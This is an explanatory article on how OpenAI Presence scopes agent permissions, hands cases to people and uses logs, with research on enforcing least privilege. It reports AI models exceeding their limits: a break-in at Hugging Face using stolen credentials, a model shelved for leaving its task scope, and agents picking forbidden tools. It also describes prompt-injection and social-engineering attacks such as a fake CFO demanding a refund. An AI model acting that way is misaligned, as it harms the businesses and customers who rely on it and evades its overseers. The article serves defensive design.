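# How OpenAI Presence limits what agents can access, hands cases to people and uses session logs

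## What OpenAI launched and the ideas needed to judge it

OpenAI Presence, launched on 22 July 2026, is a product for running AI agents inside companies, mainly to deal with customers and employees by voice or chat. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools as well as by writing or speaking. For example, a Presence agent can explain a bill, look up the account, apply the company's refund policy and issue the refund. In its launch post, OpenAI (2026) gave billing problems, insurance claims and employees' IT requests as typical jobs, and its product page adds sales enquiries, human resources and procurement.

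The access that makes such an agent useful also makes its mistakes expensive. A chatbot that misreads a policy gives a wrong answer, while an agent that misreads it can pay out money or reset the wrong person's password. OpenAI's design tries to contain this risk in three ways:

- **Job scope:** each deployment (one Presence agent set up for one company) starts with one job, and the agent gets only the knowledge, systems and actions that the job needs.
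- **Escalation:** the company decides in advance which cases need a person, and the agent passes those cases on.
- **Session logs:** the system stores records of conversations and of the actions taken in them, and teams use these records to find faults and change the agent.

OpenAI has described this design in general terms and has not published a technical architecture. To judge it, readers need to know something about how agents act on other software and about two older ideas, least privilege and human oversight.

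### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. One tool might look up an account by customer number and another might issue a refund of a given amount. When the model needs a tool, it writes a tool call, a short structured request with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the operation on the company's system and returns the result to the model as text. The model then makes another call or replies to the customer.

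OpenAI gives the example of a billing problem. The agent works out what the caller wants, verifies who is calling, looks up the account, applies company policy and takes an approved action, meaning one the company allows it to take. Several of these steps probably involve tool calls, though OpenAI does not give the sequence.

In this arrangement, only the surrounding software accesses the billing database, using a credential such as a key or a service account, and it can refuse the model's requests. So a company can limit an agent in two places. It can write the limit into the model's instructions, but the model may misapply it, or a persistent caller may get the model to ignore it. It can also put the limit in the software that carries out the requests, where a missing tool or a denied permission blocks the action no matter what the model writes. According to OpenAI's help article, Presence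 agents connect to business systems through APIs (the interfaces by which one program uses another) and through tools "with scoped permissions". That wording suggests the limits are in the software, but OpenAI has not published where the checks take place.

### Least privilege and human oversight

The idea of giving a program only the access it needs is much older than language models. In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors. They also pointed out that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

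The principle gives a fairly exact test for a billing agent. If the agent can still do its job after losing a piece of access, that access was surplus. An agent that can read every customer's account fails the test if it only ever needs the account of the person on the line, even though all of its access concerns billing.

Least privilege also has a limit, because it governs only the access that a company grants, and an agent may find a way to get more. The day before the launch, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Fagan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Presence Pitches 'Trusted' AI Agents to Enterprises*. The break-in happened while OpenAI was evaluating the models internally. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other had not been released, and they got in by exploiting a software flaw that was not yet publicly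 known and by using stolen credentials. Nothing public connects the incident to Presence, and Fagan noted that the Presence announcement did not name the model behind the product. Still, the incident is a reason to ask how well the systems around an agent would work if the agent tried to get past them.

Human oversight means that people can see what a system is doing, step in when it goes wrong and correct it afterwards. To do this, they need information, authority and enough time to use both. A company using Presence can set an approval step, where the agent must wait for permission before it acts, or have a person take over the case. Its staff can also read the logs later and decide what to change.

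These forms of oversight are easy to confuse. On the product page, OpenAI promises "human approval governing every change". In context, that refers to changes to the agent itself, such as a revised refund procedure, not to each refund the agent issues. In the launch post, OpenAI leaves each company using the agent to decide when it needs approval. A company can therefore let some actions go through with nobody watching, which is much of the product's commercial appeal. OpenAI says its own phone support line resolves 75% of inbound issues without human assistance, so oversight of most calls there has to come from rules that people wrote beforehand and records that they can read later.

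### Who can buy it and how a deployment is set up

OpenAI sells Presence to "eligible enterprise customers" in what it calls limited general availability, so a company cannot sign up online and start building. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Presence to help enterprises build AI agents* (2026) reports that the product was available to a small number of enterprises at launch. Access depends on how well a company's workflow suits the product, how ready the company is to implement it and whether OpenAI has people available to do the work. Forward Deployed Engineers (OpenAI staff who build systems with customers) and a few chosen systems integrators (consulting firms that connect business software) do this work.

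OpenAI's help article sets out six stages that a deployment typically goes through:

1. The customer and the engineers define the business outcomes, the criteria for success and the first workflows.
2. They connect the systems that the agent needs and encode policies, permissions and escalation paths.
3. They complete a security, privacy and legal review.
4. They run simulations, evaluations and acceptance tests, the last of these being the customer's check that the agent does what was agreed.
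5. They release the agent in a controlled way and monitor the outcomes.
6. They review the evidence from production and make tested improvements over time.

The second stage matters most for least privilege, because that is when a business goal becomes a list of systems and permissions. The pressure to grant too much access is also likely to be strongest then, since engineers who want a workflow to run have a reason to ask for broad access. The review in the third stage could catch excessive permissions. OpenAI places it after the engineers have connected the systems, so reviewers can examine real permissions rather than a plan. But OpenAI does not say whether the second stage uses live systems or test copies. If the systems are live, the agent may have access that no reviewer has approved yet.

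According to OpenAI's launch post, a deployment starts with "a specific job", while the help article describes it as starting with "the initial workflows". These descriptions are consistent if one job, such as insurance claims, contains several workflows. However, a broader job can justify giving the agent more access.

The last stage has no end date. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposes changes based on evidence from production, and the customer's teams test and approve them. The agent answering calls six months later may therefore differ somewhat from the one a reviewer cleared in the third stage.

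### How Presence differs from Workspace Agents

OpenAI also sells a similar product, ChatGPT Workspace Agents, which Business and Enterprise customers create, use and share inside ChatGPT and Slack, the workplace messaging service. *OpenAI Presence wants to make AI agents production-ready for businesses* (Kobsik, 2026) describes them as customizable "GPTs" built mostly for internal use, while Presence is for production deployments. Presence also covers internal uses such as IT help desks and human resources, so the clearer difference is who builds the agents. An employee can make a Workspace Agent through the ChatGPT interface, whereas OpenAI or a partner scopes, tests and deploys each Presence agent with the customer.

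### Who was using it

OpenAI called Presence "battle-tested" and "proven in leading enterprises", but the only production deployment it named was its own English-language phone support line. The customers it named at launch were at an earlier stage. BBVA, a Spanish bank, was "exploring" voice support for everyday banking in Mexico. SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, was "testing" customer conversations in Japanese. The insurer IAG (Insurance Australia Group) was "exploring" support for customers during events such as severe weather.

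Fagan noticed this on the day of the launch, though her article describes BBVA as "testing" Presence and IAG as "piloting" it, both stronger terms than OpenAI used. BBVA's head of AI transformation in Mexico called the bank a "design partner", meaning a customer that helps shape a product during its development. OpenAI does say that Presence grew out of years of deploying agents with customers, and "battle-tested" may refer to that earlier work. But it has not named those deployments or published their results, so outsiders cannot assess them.

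IAG has given the most detail about its plans. Musselwhite (2026), in *IAG partners with OpenAI to explore agent-based voice solutions*, reported a week after the launch that the insurer would look first at claims from natural disasters and expected delivery to begin in the first half of its 2027 financial year (July to December 2026). IAG aims to free up staff for complex cases during major events, according to iTnews' *IAG turns to OpenAI Presence for faster disaster claims response*. The company has since put more weight on the project and sees the partnership as key to speeding up its adoption of AI, according to iTnews' *IAG sets hefty AI budget for next financial year*. That describes IAG's intentions and does not show that an agent is already taking claims.

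By early December 2026, OpenAI had still not named an outside company with Presence in production, and its undated page for enterprise buyers still described limited general availability with no self-serve version. OpenAI's Presence pages do not connect Presence to Business Agents, a newer product that is easy to mistake for an expansion of it. OpenAI opened a beta of Business Agents on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Business Profiles and Customer Agents to ChatGPT*, the beta lets qualifying American e-commerce and online-service firms offer agents to customers within ChatGPT.

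### What OpenAI has left open

Much of what an outside assessor would want to know varies by customer. OpenAI's list of controls includes approval steps, guardrails (checks that can intervene when a conversation or action leaves the company's limits) and session records, but it is introduced with the words "depending on the deployment, these can include". Read strictly, that wording describes what a customer can have, without committing OpenAI to a minimum that every Presence agent must meet.

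| Matter | What OpenAI has stated | What it leaves to each deployment or has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The main components, among them policies, guardrails, approved actions and simulations | How the components connect, and which checks run outside the model |
| Models | OpenAI models, in a configuration selected for the workflow | Which models run in any named deployment, including the phone line |
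| Permissions | Scoped access through APIs and tools | The exact permissions, the credentials behind them, and whether access narrows to one customer's records during a call |
| Session logs | Session records and action histories that teams can review | What the system logs and masks, how long it keeps the data, where, and who can read it |
| Handoff to a person | Escalation paths with structured context for the receiving team | The routing, the contact-center integration and the design of the handoff |
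| Commercial terms | Pricing specific to each customer | Any price list, capacity figure or standard service commitment |

Some of this variation is reasonable. A bank and a software company have different systems and legal duties, so one retention period is unlikely to suit both. OpenAI directs customers to the approved architecture, security documentation and contract for their own deployment, and calls the deployment documentation the definitive source on data handling and security. Customers can therefore get answers that aren't available to the public.

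Differences between customers do less to explain the lack of published detail about Presence's architecture. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper also includes the principle of open design, which holds that a system's protection should not depend on keeping its design secret, and that an open design lets many reviewers look for flaws. Nothing suggests that Presence relies on secrecy for its security, but each customer can examine only its own deployment, and outside researchers have no common design to examine. If one company finds a flaw in how Presence enforces permissions, it can't tell from the published material whether other deployments have the same flaw.

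## Limiting an agent to one job

According to OpenAI's launch post, a Presence agent gets "only the knowledge and system access required for that job". A company can apply part of this limit fairly easily by removing access to every system and action unrelated to the job. Limiting which customers' records the agent can reach during a call takes more work, and usually matters more for a support line. OpenAI's wording clearly covers systems and actions, but it is unclear whether it also covers limits on individual customers' records.

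### From a job to a list of permissions

A hypothetical agent refunds duplicate subscription charges. A customer calls to say the company charged them twice for the same month and asks for a refund.

Defining the job means writing down where it begins and ends. This one begins when a verified customer reports a duplicate charge and ends with a refund, an explanation of why there is no duplicate, or a transfer to a person. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, builds this step into its agent product, Agentforce. The company's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* describes "topics", each a set of actions for one function, so that an agent for order management handles returns but not installation bookings. The definition has to be narrow to be useful, because "billing support" would justify almost any billing permission, while "refund duplicate subscription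 charges" justifies only a few.

For knowledge, the agent needs the refund policy and a procedure that defines a duplicate. It doesn't need the rest of the company's internal documents. Extra documents carry some risk even if the agent can only read them, because it might repeat confidential text to a caller or apply another product's rule.

The engineers then connect the billing system through tools, each of which they can restrict. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which least privilege can apply: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool, what inputs the agent may supply, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. A tool that can run any query on the billing database would violate least privilege at most of these levels. This agent needs far less access, and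 can instead use a tool that takes no customer number and returns only the verified caller's recent charges.

Finally, the company marks which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which it cannot take. The amounts and periods in this table are only examples.

| Task | Tool or source | Limit in the software | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the refund rules | Refund policy and duplicate-charge procedure | Read-only, these two documents | Allowed |
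| Find the duplicate | List charges | Caller's account, last 90 days, no card numbers | Allowed |
| Return the money | Refund a charge | One of two matching charges, up to $100, once, to the card that paid | Allowed |
| Return a larger sum | Refund a charge | Same conditions, above $100 | Approval step |
| Record the outcome | Add a case note | Caller's case, no edits to older notes | Allowed |
| Pass the case on | Transfer to a person | Current conversation | Allowed |
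| Change card details, cancel plans or export records | None | No tool and no permission | Not available |

Most of the protection comes from the third column. If the refund tool itself checks for two matching charges, a caller who convinces the agent that a charge was duplicated still can't get a refund for a single charge.

### Counting excess access

Excess access is the access a company has granted an agent that its current task doesn't need. Each permission can be counted as a pair of one operation and one record, such as "refund" and "customer 4,071". If the company has granted the set of pairs *G* and the task needs the set *N*, the excess is every pair in *G* that is not in *N*. When *G* includes all of *N*, the size of the excess is |*G*| − |*N*|.

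Suppose the company has a million customers with one billing record each, and the agent's credential can read all of them. This access fits the agent's billing job, but a call about one customer's duplicate charge needs only one record. The agent can also read the other 999,999, which it has no reason to read for that call.

Permission to issue refunds adds a second operation on each record. The next table compares three permission grants for the same call, which needs one read and one refund. The general billing role in the first row also includes three operations the job never uses.

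| Grant | Operations | Records | Pairs granted | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General billing role | 5 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 4,999,998 |
| Limited to the job | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,999,998 |
| Limited to the job and the caller | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

How much access an agent needs depends on the period considered. Over a year it might serve several hundred thousand customers, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so a reviewer may reasonably approve access to every record. For any one call, though, the agent needs almost none of that access. Engineers can't remove the excess with a permission set once at deployment. The software has to set the limit again for each call, based on the caller's verified identity, so a mistake in verification gives the agent access to the wrong record.

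The count gives reading a record the same weight as paying money out of it and doesn't account for what each record contains. A company could refine the count by counting fields separately or by weighting each operation by the harm it could do.

### Three ways to set the limits

Companies can give each agent its own identity, let it act with a user's permissions, or have a policy engine outside the model check every call. Many products combine these methods.

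An agent with its own identity logs in as itself instead of through a shared account, so administrators can see and revoke its access without affecting anyone else. Microsoft offers this in Entra Agent ID and blocks some grants entirely, such as making an agent a Global Administrator or letting it rewrite every user account. Agents can still hold powerful roles, including Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which manage a company's email and document systems. In Salesforce's Agentforce, each agent has a "running user", an identity that determines what the agent can access. Salesforce advises customers to design permissions for the agent itself instead of basing them on a human user's needs.

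OpenAI describes a similar way to limit access on Frontier, its platform for running what it calls AI coworkers. It says agent identities on Frontier let a company "scope access to exactly what each task requires". Neither the launch post nor the help article for Presence mentions Frontier, so it is unclear whether Presence agents use these identities.

A separate identity does not by itself solve the problem of the million records, because the agent's permissions stay the same whoever is calling. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that draws organization charts and may need permission to read every employee's profile.

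With borrowed rights, the agent acts under the permissions of the person it is helping. In another of Microsoft's examples, an agent that schedules meetings for Alice can manage only her calendar. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has described how to pass a user's authorization through the agent to the systems behind it. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* covers AWS's demonstration, in which sales and finance staff use the same agent. The database returns only the records open to the employee's department, even if the agent requests others.

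This removes most of the read access the agent doesn't need, though a user's rights can also be too broad for the task. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out that a person opens records one at a time and chooses what to carry elsewhere, while an agent with the same credential can collect everything the credential gives access to. Customers may have the right to see their own charges, but companies do not normally let them issue their own refunds. The refund agent therefore needs some authority of its own, and something has to limit that authority.

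A policy engine can do this by checking each tool call against written rules before the call runs. AWS made one generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). By default, it blocks any call that no rule permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives rules that permit refunds under $500 and forbid any refund more than 90 days after the order. It also describes the failure from the billing example, in which an agent looks up one customer's data during another customer's session.

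These rules can combine facts from two sources. The customer's identity or tier comes from a signed token that the model cannot change. The model sets the refund amount in its tool call, so the rule has to restrict it. Some rules can also depend on earlier events. The documentation for AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that require an approval before a transfer or keep a running total under a budget. Together, these rules could express most of the refund agent's permission table. But the engine checks only calls that pass through AWS's gateway, so it doesn't check calls to tools that engineers connect another way.

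A sensible design for the refund agent would use parts of all three. The agent would have its own identity, so that the billing system can distinguish its actions from an employee's. The caller's verified identity would determine which record the agent uses, and a policy engine would limit the refund. OpenAI's phrase "scoped permissions" could describe this design or much looser ones.

### Why an instruction is a weaker limit

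Telling the agent in its instructions which tools it must not use would save a company most of this work, but it is less reliable than removing those tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three models on 200 tasks each that tempted them to use a tool outside their role, with 71 to 182 tools in view. Even when the instructions listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others, the models chose a forbidden tool in 4.0%, 11.5% and 37.0% of tasks. When software removed the forbidden tools from the list, the rate fell to zero for all three models.

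In one task, similar to the refund example, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override its access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the refund tool.

Uppala didn't let the models decline to call a tool, and the tasks were adversarial, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary call would go wrong. The two kinds of limit differ whatever the percentages are. An instruction is one of several pieces of text that shape the model's output, including the caller's words, whereas a permission check does not use the caller's words. The check has to run when the agent makes a tool call, not only when the software draws up the list of tools, because a model can write the name of a tool that isn't on its list. Uppala's software therefore checks each call again before passing it on.

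Models also use more access than they need when nobody is trying to trick them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could complete the task. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a dropped connection. The study counted how often a model used a broad tool while it still had a narrow one to try, and six of the eleven did so in more than 30% of scenarios.

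OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%, but errors affected it strongly. It used a broad tool 5 times without trying a narrow one first, 13 times after trying one narrow tool, and 35 times after trying two. All eleven models are older than the GPT-6 family that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, so current rates may differ. Still, the finding suggests that if the refund agent also has a tool for adjusting account balances, a timeout in the refund tool may be enough to make the agent adjust the balance instead.

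General safety training did not reduce agents' use of overly broad tools. When Yang and colleagues applied a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, one small model's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of overly broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, cutting the rate for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 64.9% to 27.0%. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools also helped, but less so once tools began to fail.

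*FORTIS* (2026) offers some reasons for the pattern, again from ordinary use without attackers. The models it covers preferred tools with fewer required inputs, even when they had the extra information. They also switched to more powerful tools because an optional feature was missing. The preference for fewer inputs is a problem for anyone designing permissions, because a narrow tool often requires more of them. For example, a safe refund tool might require a charge number and a reason, while a general balance tool needs only an amount.

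Two events at OpenAI in 2026 bear generally on these limits, though neither was a Presence failure. The first is the Hugging Face break-in, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "significant security incident", as Fagan reported. The models used stolen credentials. A company's best defense against this is to keep its own credentials where the model can't read them and to limit what each one can access, so that a stolen one is of little use.

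The other event came in September, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI said the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). A clear job description can't rule out that behavior, but an agent that strays from its job does much less damage if it has no tools for anything else.

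### Experiments with enforced limits

The refund agent has a fixed job, so its designers can write most of its permissions in advance. Researchers have also tested whether software can narrow an agent's access for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checker between the agent and its tools. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules that specify which tool calls the task needs and what inputs they can use. For example, a rule might let the agent message only Alice. The checker blocks any call that matches no rule.

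As the agent learns more about the task, the language model proposes changes to the rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then determines whether each change narrows or widens the agent's access. Changes that narrow it take effect immediately, but changes that widen it need approval. So even if a hidden instruction misleads the model that writes the rules, that model cannot add a permission unless someone approves it.

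Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses prompt injection, where text placed in an agent's input tries to make it follow someone else's instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents ran on OpenAI's older GPT-4o and completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks.

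For these tests, the researchers had deliberately used an approver that accepted every request to widen access. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each change that widened access, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes widened access, so the reviewer had little to review.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write. It also notes that Progent checks tool calls but not what the agent tells the user. In the refund example, such a checker could stop an improper refund but not a false promise of one.

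Later systems have produced similar results. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system called Omega. In tests with simulated tools, its rules cut the success rate of privilege-escalation attacks, which try to gain extra access, from 99.5% to zero. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks, just before each call runs, whether the authenticated request authorizes it. In 79 comparisons drawn from eight benchmarks, this system had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks by at most three percentage points.

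Millstone and colleagues tested the setup closest to a company's support desk. Their agents worked on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two widely used systems for tracking requests. The owner of the data sets a maximum level of access, and the rules for a particular agent can only reduce it. Software outside the model checks each request, then removes forbidden records and fields from the reply before the model sees it. The researchers work at Redpanda, which runs a version of this system in production, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they released a prototype and set their tasks and scoring before the main run.

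A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. Agents with written data-handling rules failed in 57.6% of trials, and agents that also had the outside checks failed in 0.2%. The gap shrinks to 41.2 percentage points when each family of related scenarios gets equal weight, which is a fairer comparison because some families had many more trials than others.

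Written rules mainly changed what the agents said. They cut the share of answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. A company that checked only its agent's answers would miss most of this exposure.

The same researchers also added the protections one layer at a time. With limits on records alone, 46.7% of trials avoided a failure. Removing sensitive fields from permitted records raised the share to 69.4%, and hiding or guarding further fields raised it to 88.6%. The share reached 100% on these tasks only after the software also masked secrets inside free text. So even an agent that can open only the caller's record may see too much, for example if that record contains notes that staff wrote for one another.

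### How access grows

OpenAI says customers can start with one job and "expand to new use cases without starting over". Reusing tests and escalation rules makes sense, but permissions need more care, because each new job adds some and there is no obvious time to remove the old ones.

Suppose the refund agent later takes on a second job, updating card details. A fraudster who has passed the identity check in a customer's name could then replace the customer's card with their own and ask for a refund. The permission table guards against this by sending refunds to the card used for the purchase. If the engineers had written "the card on file" instead, the two jobs together would allow a theft that neither allowed alone, and a reviewer who looked only at the new permission might not notice.

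Splitting the jobs between two agents doesn't necessarily help. If one agent changes cards and another issues refunds, a caller can use one after the other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions held by different agents in a company can combine across departments.

Access can also spread through templates. Microsoft lets administrators grant a permission once to a "blueprint", and every agent identity made from it inherits that permission. This avoids repeated consent requests, but a permission that one agent needed also reaches all the others. The blueprint also holds the credentials, as Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out, so an attacker who obtains them may be able to affect every agent created from it. To partly offset these risks, Microsoft requires a human sponsor for each agent and offers access packages that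 expire unless someone renews them.

Even a careful reviewer may miss that a change widens access. In an example from AWS, a rule blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an engineer adds a condition so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The new rule is longer and looks stricter, but it allows a discount on an order for 73 units, which the old rule blocked. AWS's analysis tool compares the two versions and labels the new one "more permissive". A label like this would be useful for the updates that Codex proposes in Presence, but OpenAI has not said whether its review process marks updates that widen access.

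*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a more flexible arrangement. The agent normally has a small amount of access and can request more, within limits set by its owner. Each extension uses up part of a budget, and extensions use more of it as the agent's power grows. Some combinations of permissions are never allowed, however much of the budget is left. These might reasonably include the power to change a card and issue a refund in the same call. If the agent keeps requesting the same extra permission, the owner gets a prompt to reconsider its normal level of access and decides whether to expand it.

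### The cost of a tight scope

Every restriction can also block legitimate work. In tests by Millstone and colleagues, the outside checks cut the share of tasks that agents completed from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of this drop was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks involved requests that the rules were supposed to block or hold for a decision. But agents completed only 71.7% of the tasks in which the software trimmed the request or the reply, compared with 90.0% of those it let through unchanged. Only five tasks went through unchanged, too few to show how often such a system would obstruct ordinary customers. The checks also raised the share of tasks that agents completed without exposing protected information, from 22.0% to 58.9%.

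Uppala also tested harmless requests. Compared with written restrictions, hiding forbidden tools raised one model's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered another's from 60.7% to 48.6%.

For these reasons, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that developers measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks they block. OpenAI has not published such figures for Presence or said how many calls to its own phone line needed a person because the agent lacked a permission. That number matters because managers see a refused action as a longer call or another case for staff, but see no effect from excess access until something goes wrong. A company that judges its agent mainly by the share of calls it resolves will tend to widen the agent's access.

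The refund agent's strictest rule, which confines it to the caller's account, would also make it miss some valid claims. For example, a customer might sign up twice with different email addresses and pay for both subscriptions with one card. The agent would see only one of the charges and conclude that there was no duplicate.

Catching this case would not justify opening all million records to the agent. The company could instead add a tool that reports only whether the same card has paid for another account. But even short answers can leak information if the agent chooses the question. In one trial by Millstone and colleagues, an agent could not see a protected email field but could search it, and it narrowed down the contents by counting how many records matched different names. A safer tool would take the card from the verified caller's own record, prevent the agent from entering another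 one, and send any match to a person.

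## Identity checks, approvals and guardrails during a conversation

Once its permissions are set, the refund agent can take calls. Suppose a customer calls to say the company charged them $30 twice in March for one subscription. The table follows the five steps in OpenAI's example of a billing call. OpenAI has not published what happens inside each step, so the details are a plausible reconstruction.

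| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | The caller's words | A type of request, here a duplicate charge | The agent mistakes a cancellation for a refund request |
| Verify the customer | Evidence of identity, such as a code sent to the phone on file | The one account this call may use, or a refusal | An impostor passes, or the real customer fails |
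| Look up the account | The verified identity | Recent charges | The software returns too much, or stored text contains hidden instructions |
| Apply the policy | The charges and the refund procedure | A decision to refund, refuse, seek approval or transfer the case | The agent takes the caller's word for something the records should settle |
| Take the action | A charge number and an amount | A refund and a confirmation | A retry after a timeout pays the customer twice |

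In this order, the agent starts working on what the caller says before anyone has checked who the caller is, so the account tools should refuse every request until verification succeeds. Even a rule this simple can go wrong. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written customer-service policies into rules that software enforces. One policy required agents to authenticate the user before any action, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that authenticate users, so no caller could have passed.

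### Verifying the caller

A company can check something the caller knows, such as a security answer, something they have, such as a phone that receives a code, or something about them, such as their face or voice. OpenAI says only that it confirms the authentication design for each deployment.

Whatever the method, software outside the model should decide whether the caller has passed the identity check. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) built a simulated bank that worked this way. The voice agent asked for a phone number and a security answer and sent them to an authentication function. If both matched, the function returned a session token, a temporary code required for later account operations.

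The researchers tested seven models as voice agents for the bank, an IT help desk and a logistics firm. Another model played a caller who had up to ten exchanges to persuade the agent to break its rules. When agents could read customer records directly, callers got past the identity check in 9.2% to 18.0% of attempts, depending on the model. When agents could only send queries through an intermediate layer, no attempt succeeded. This is probably because an agent that can read the records can see the right answer, so a caller may get the agent to reveal it or to accept an answer that is only close.

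Restricting access was less effective against callers who pushed for things they weren't entitled to, such as a higher credit limit. Those attempts still succeeded 3.2% to 14.8% of the time. The closed models tested were from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generations, so newer ones may resist better.

Identity checks are also harder to enforce during a live conversation. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on support tasks in which someone cited urgency or a manager's authority to get a refund or an email change without verification. Any refund to an unverified person counted as a failure, regardless of what the agent said. Models failed 4.0% of the time when they worked alone and 16.9% when a simulated user took part. The size of the effect is uncertain because the benchmark has only three tasks of this kind, one of them a legitimate request.

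Meta had a failure of this kind in 2026. In March, the company announced that its AI support assistant would be able to reset passwords on Facebook and Instagram, according to 404 Media. Hackers then used the assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including one belonging to the Obama White House, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. They asked it to link a new email address to someone else's account, and the reset code went to the new address. According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General, the breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people. The true number may be lower, because Meta said its count for Nebraska could include owners who had logged in legitimately.

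Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared the attack to talking a human support worker into granting access. Meta instead wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general that the tool itself had "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code had kept the system from comparing the new address with the one on the account.

Under either explanation, the fix is for the reset function to compare the addresses itself, so that nothing a caller says to the assistant can send the link elsewhere. Meta said it would repair that check before relaunching the tool. The attackers could not get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

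Some attackers also got past Meta's automated identity check by using AI to turn victims' public photos into realistic selfie videos, according to a security blog cited by The Decoder. Meta's letter does not mention such videos. A phone line that recognized customers by voice would face a similar risk from cloned speech. A code sent to a phone number already on file doesn't depend on how the caller looks or sounds, but it offers no protection if an attacker can change the number first.

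OpenAI has said little about how its own phone line verifies callers. Its launch post says that the line does verify them and uses account context. *AI phone support*, an OpenAI help page, explains that people can call without a ChatGPT account, but not how the agent checks who they are. OpenAI sends people with compromised accounts to a different support channel, which is a sensible limit because an attacker may already control the email address or phone that a check would use.

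An identity check needs to be stronger when an impostor could gain more by passing it. The refund agent can return money only to the card used for the purchase, so an impostor who passes the check gets no money but may hear details of the customer's account. If the agent could also change the email address on the account, the impostor could take over the account.

### Acting alone, waiting for approval or passing the case on

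Once the agent has found the duplicate charge, it may act alone, wait for approval or pass the case to a person, depending on policies that OpenAI leaves each company to set. The agent keeps the case while it waits for approval of a single action, but in a takeover a person gets the whole case.

To choose between these outcomes, the company needs to consider whether the refund exceeds a cap, whose account is involved and whether it could undo a mistake. These examples use the $100 cap from the permission table.

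| Request | Amount | Account | If the refund is a mistake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return one of two matching $30 charges to the card that paid | Below the cap | Verified caller's | The company can bill the customer again | The agent acts alone |
| Return one of two matching $240 charges to the card that paid | Above the cap | Verified caller's | The company can bill again, but has more to lose | The agent waits for approval |
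| Send $30 to a different card | Below the cap | Verified caller's | The money is probably gone | A person takes over |
| Refund $30 on a relative's account | Below the cap | Someone else's | The company has acted on an account without its owner's consent | A person takes over |

A company can estimate where to put the cap. Suppose that a share *p* of the refunds the agent proposes are mistakes and that reviewers catch a share *d* of them. Without a review, the company would recover a share *r* of the money it paid by mistake. Reviewing a refund of amount *A* then saves *p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *A* on average. If a review costs *c*, it pays for itself when

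*A* > *c* / (*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*)).

For example, if a review costs $3, 4% of proposed refunds are mistakes, reviewers catch three quarters of them, and the company recovers none of the money it refunds by mistake, the cap should be $3 / (0.04 × 0.75) = $100. If the company could recover half of that money, the cap would rise to $200.

The formula treats the share of mistakes as fixed, but that share may change once callers learn the cap. If refunds under $100 go through immediately, some people will ask for $99 or call again every week, so the company also needs a limit on total refunds per account.

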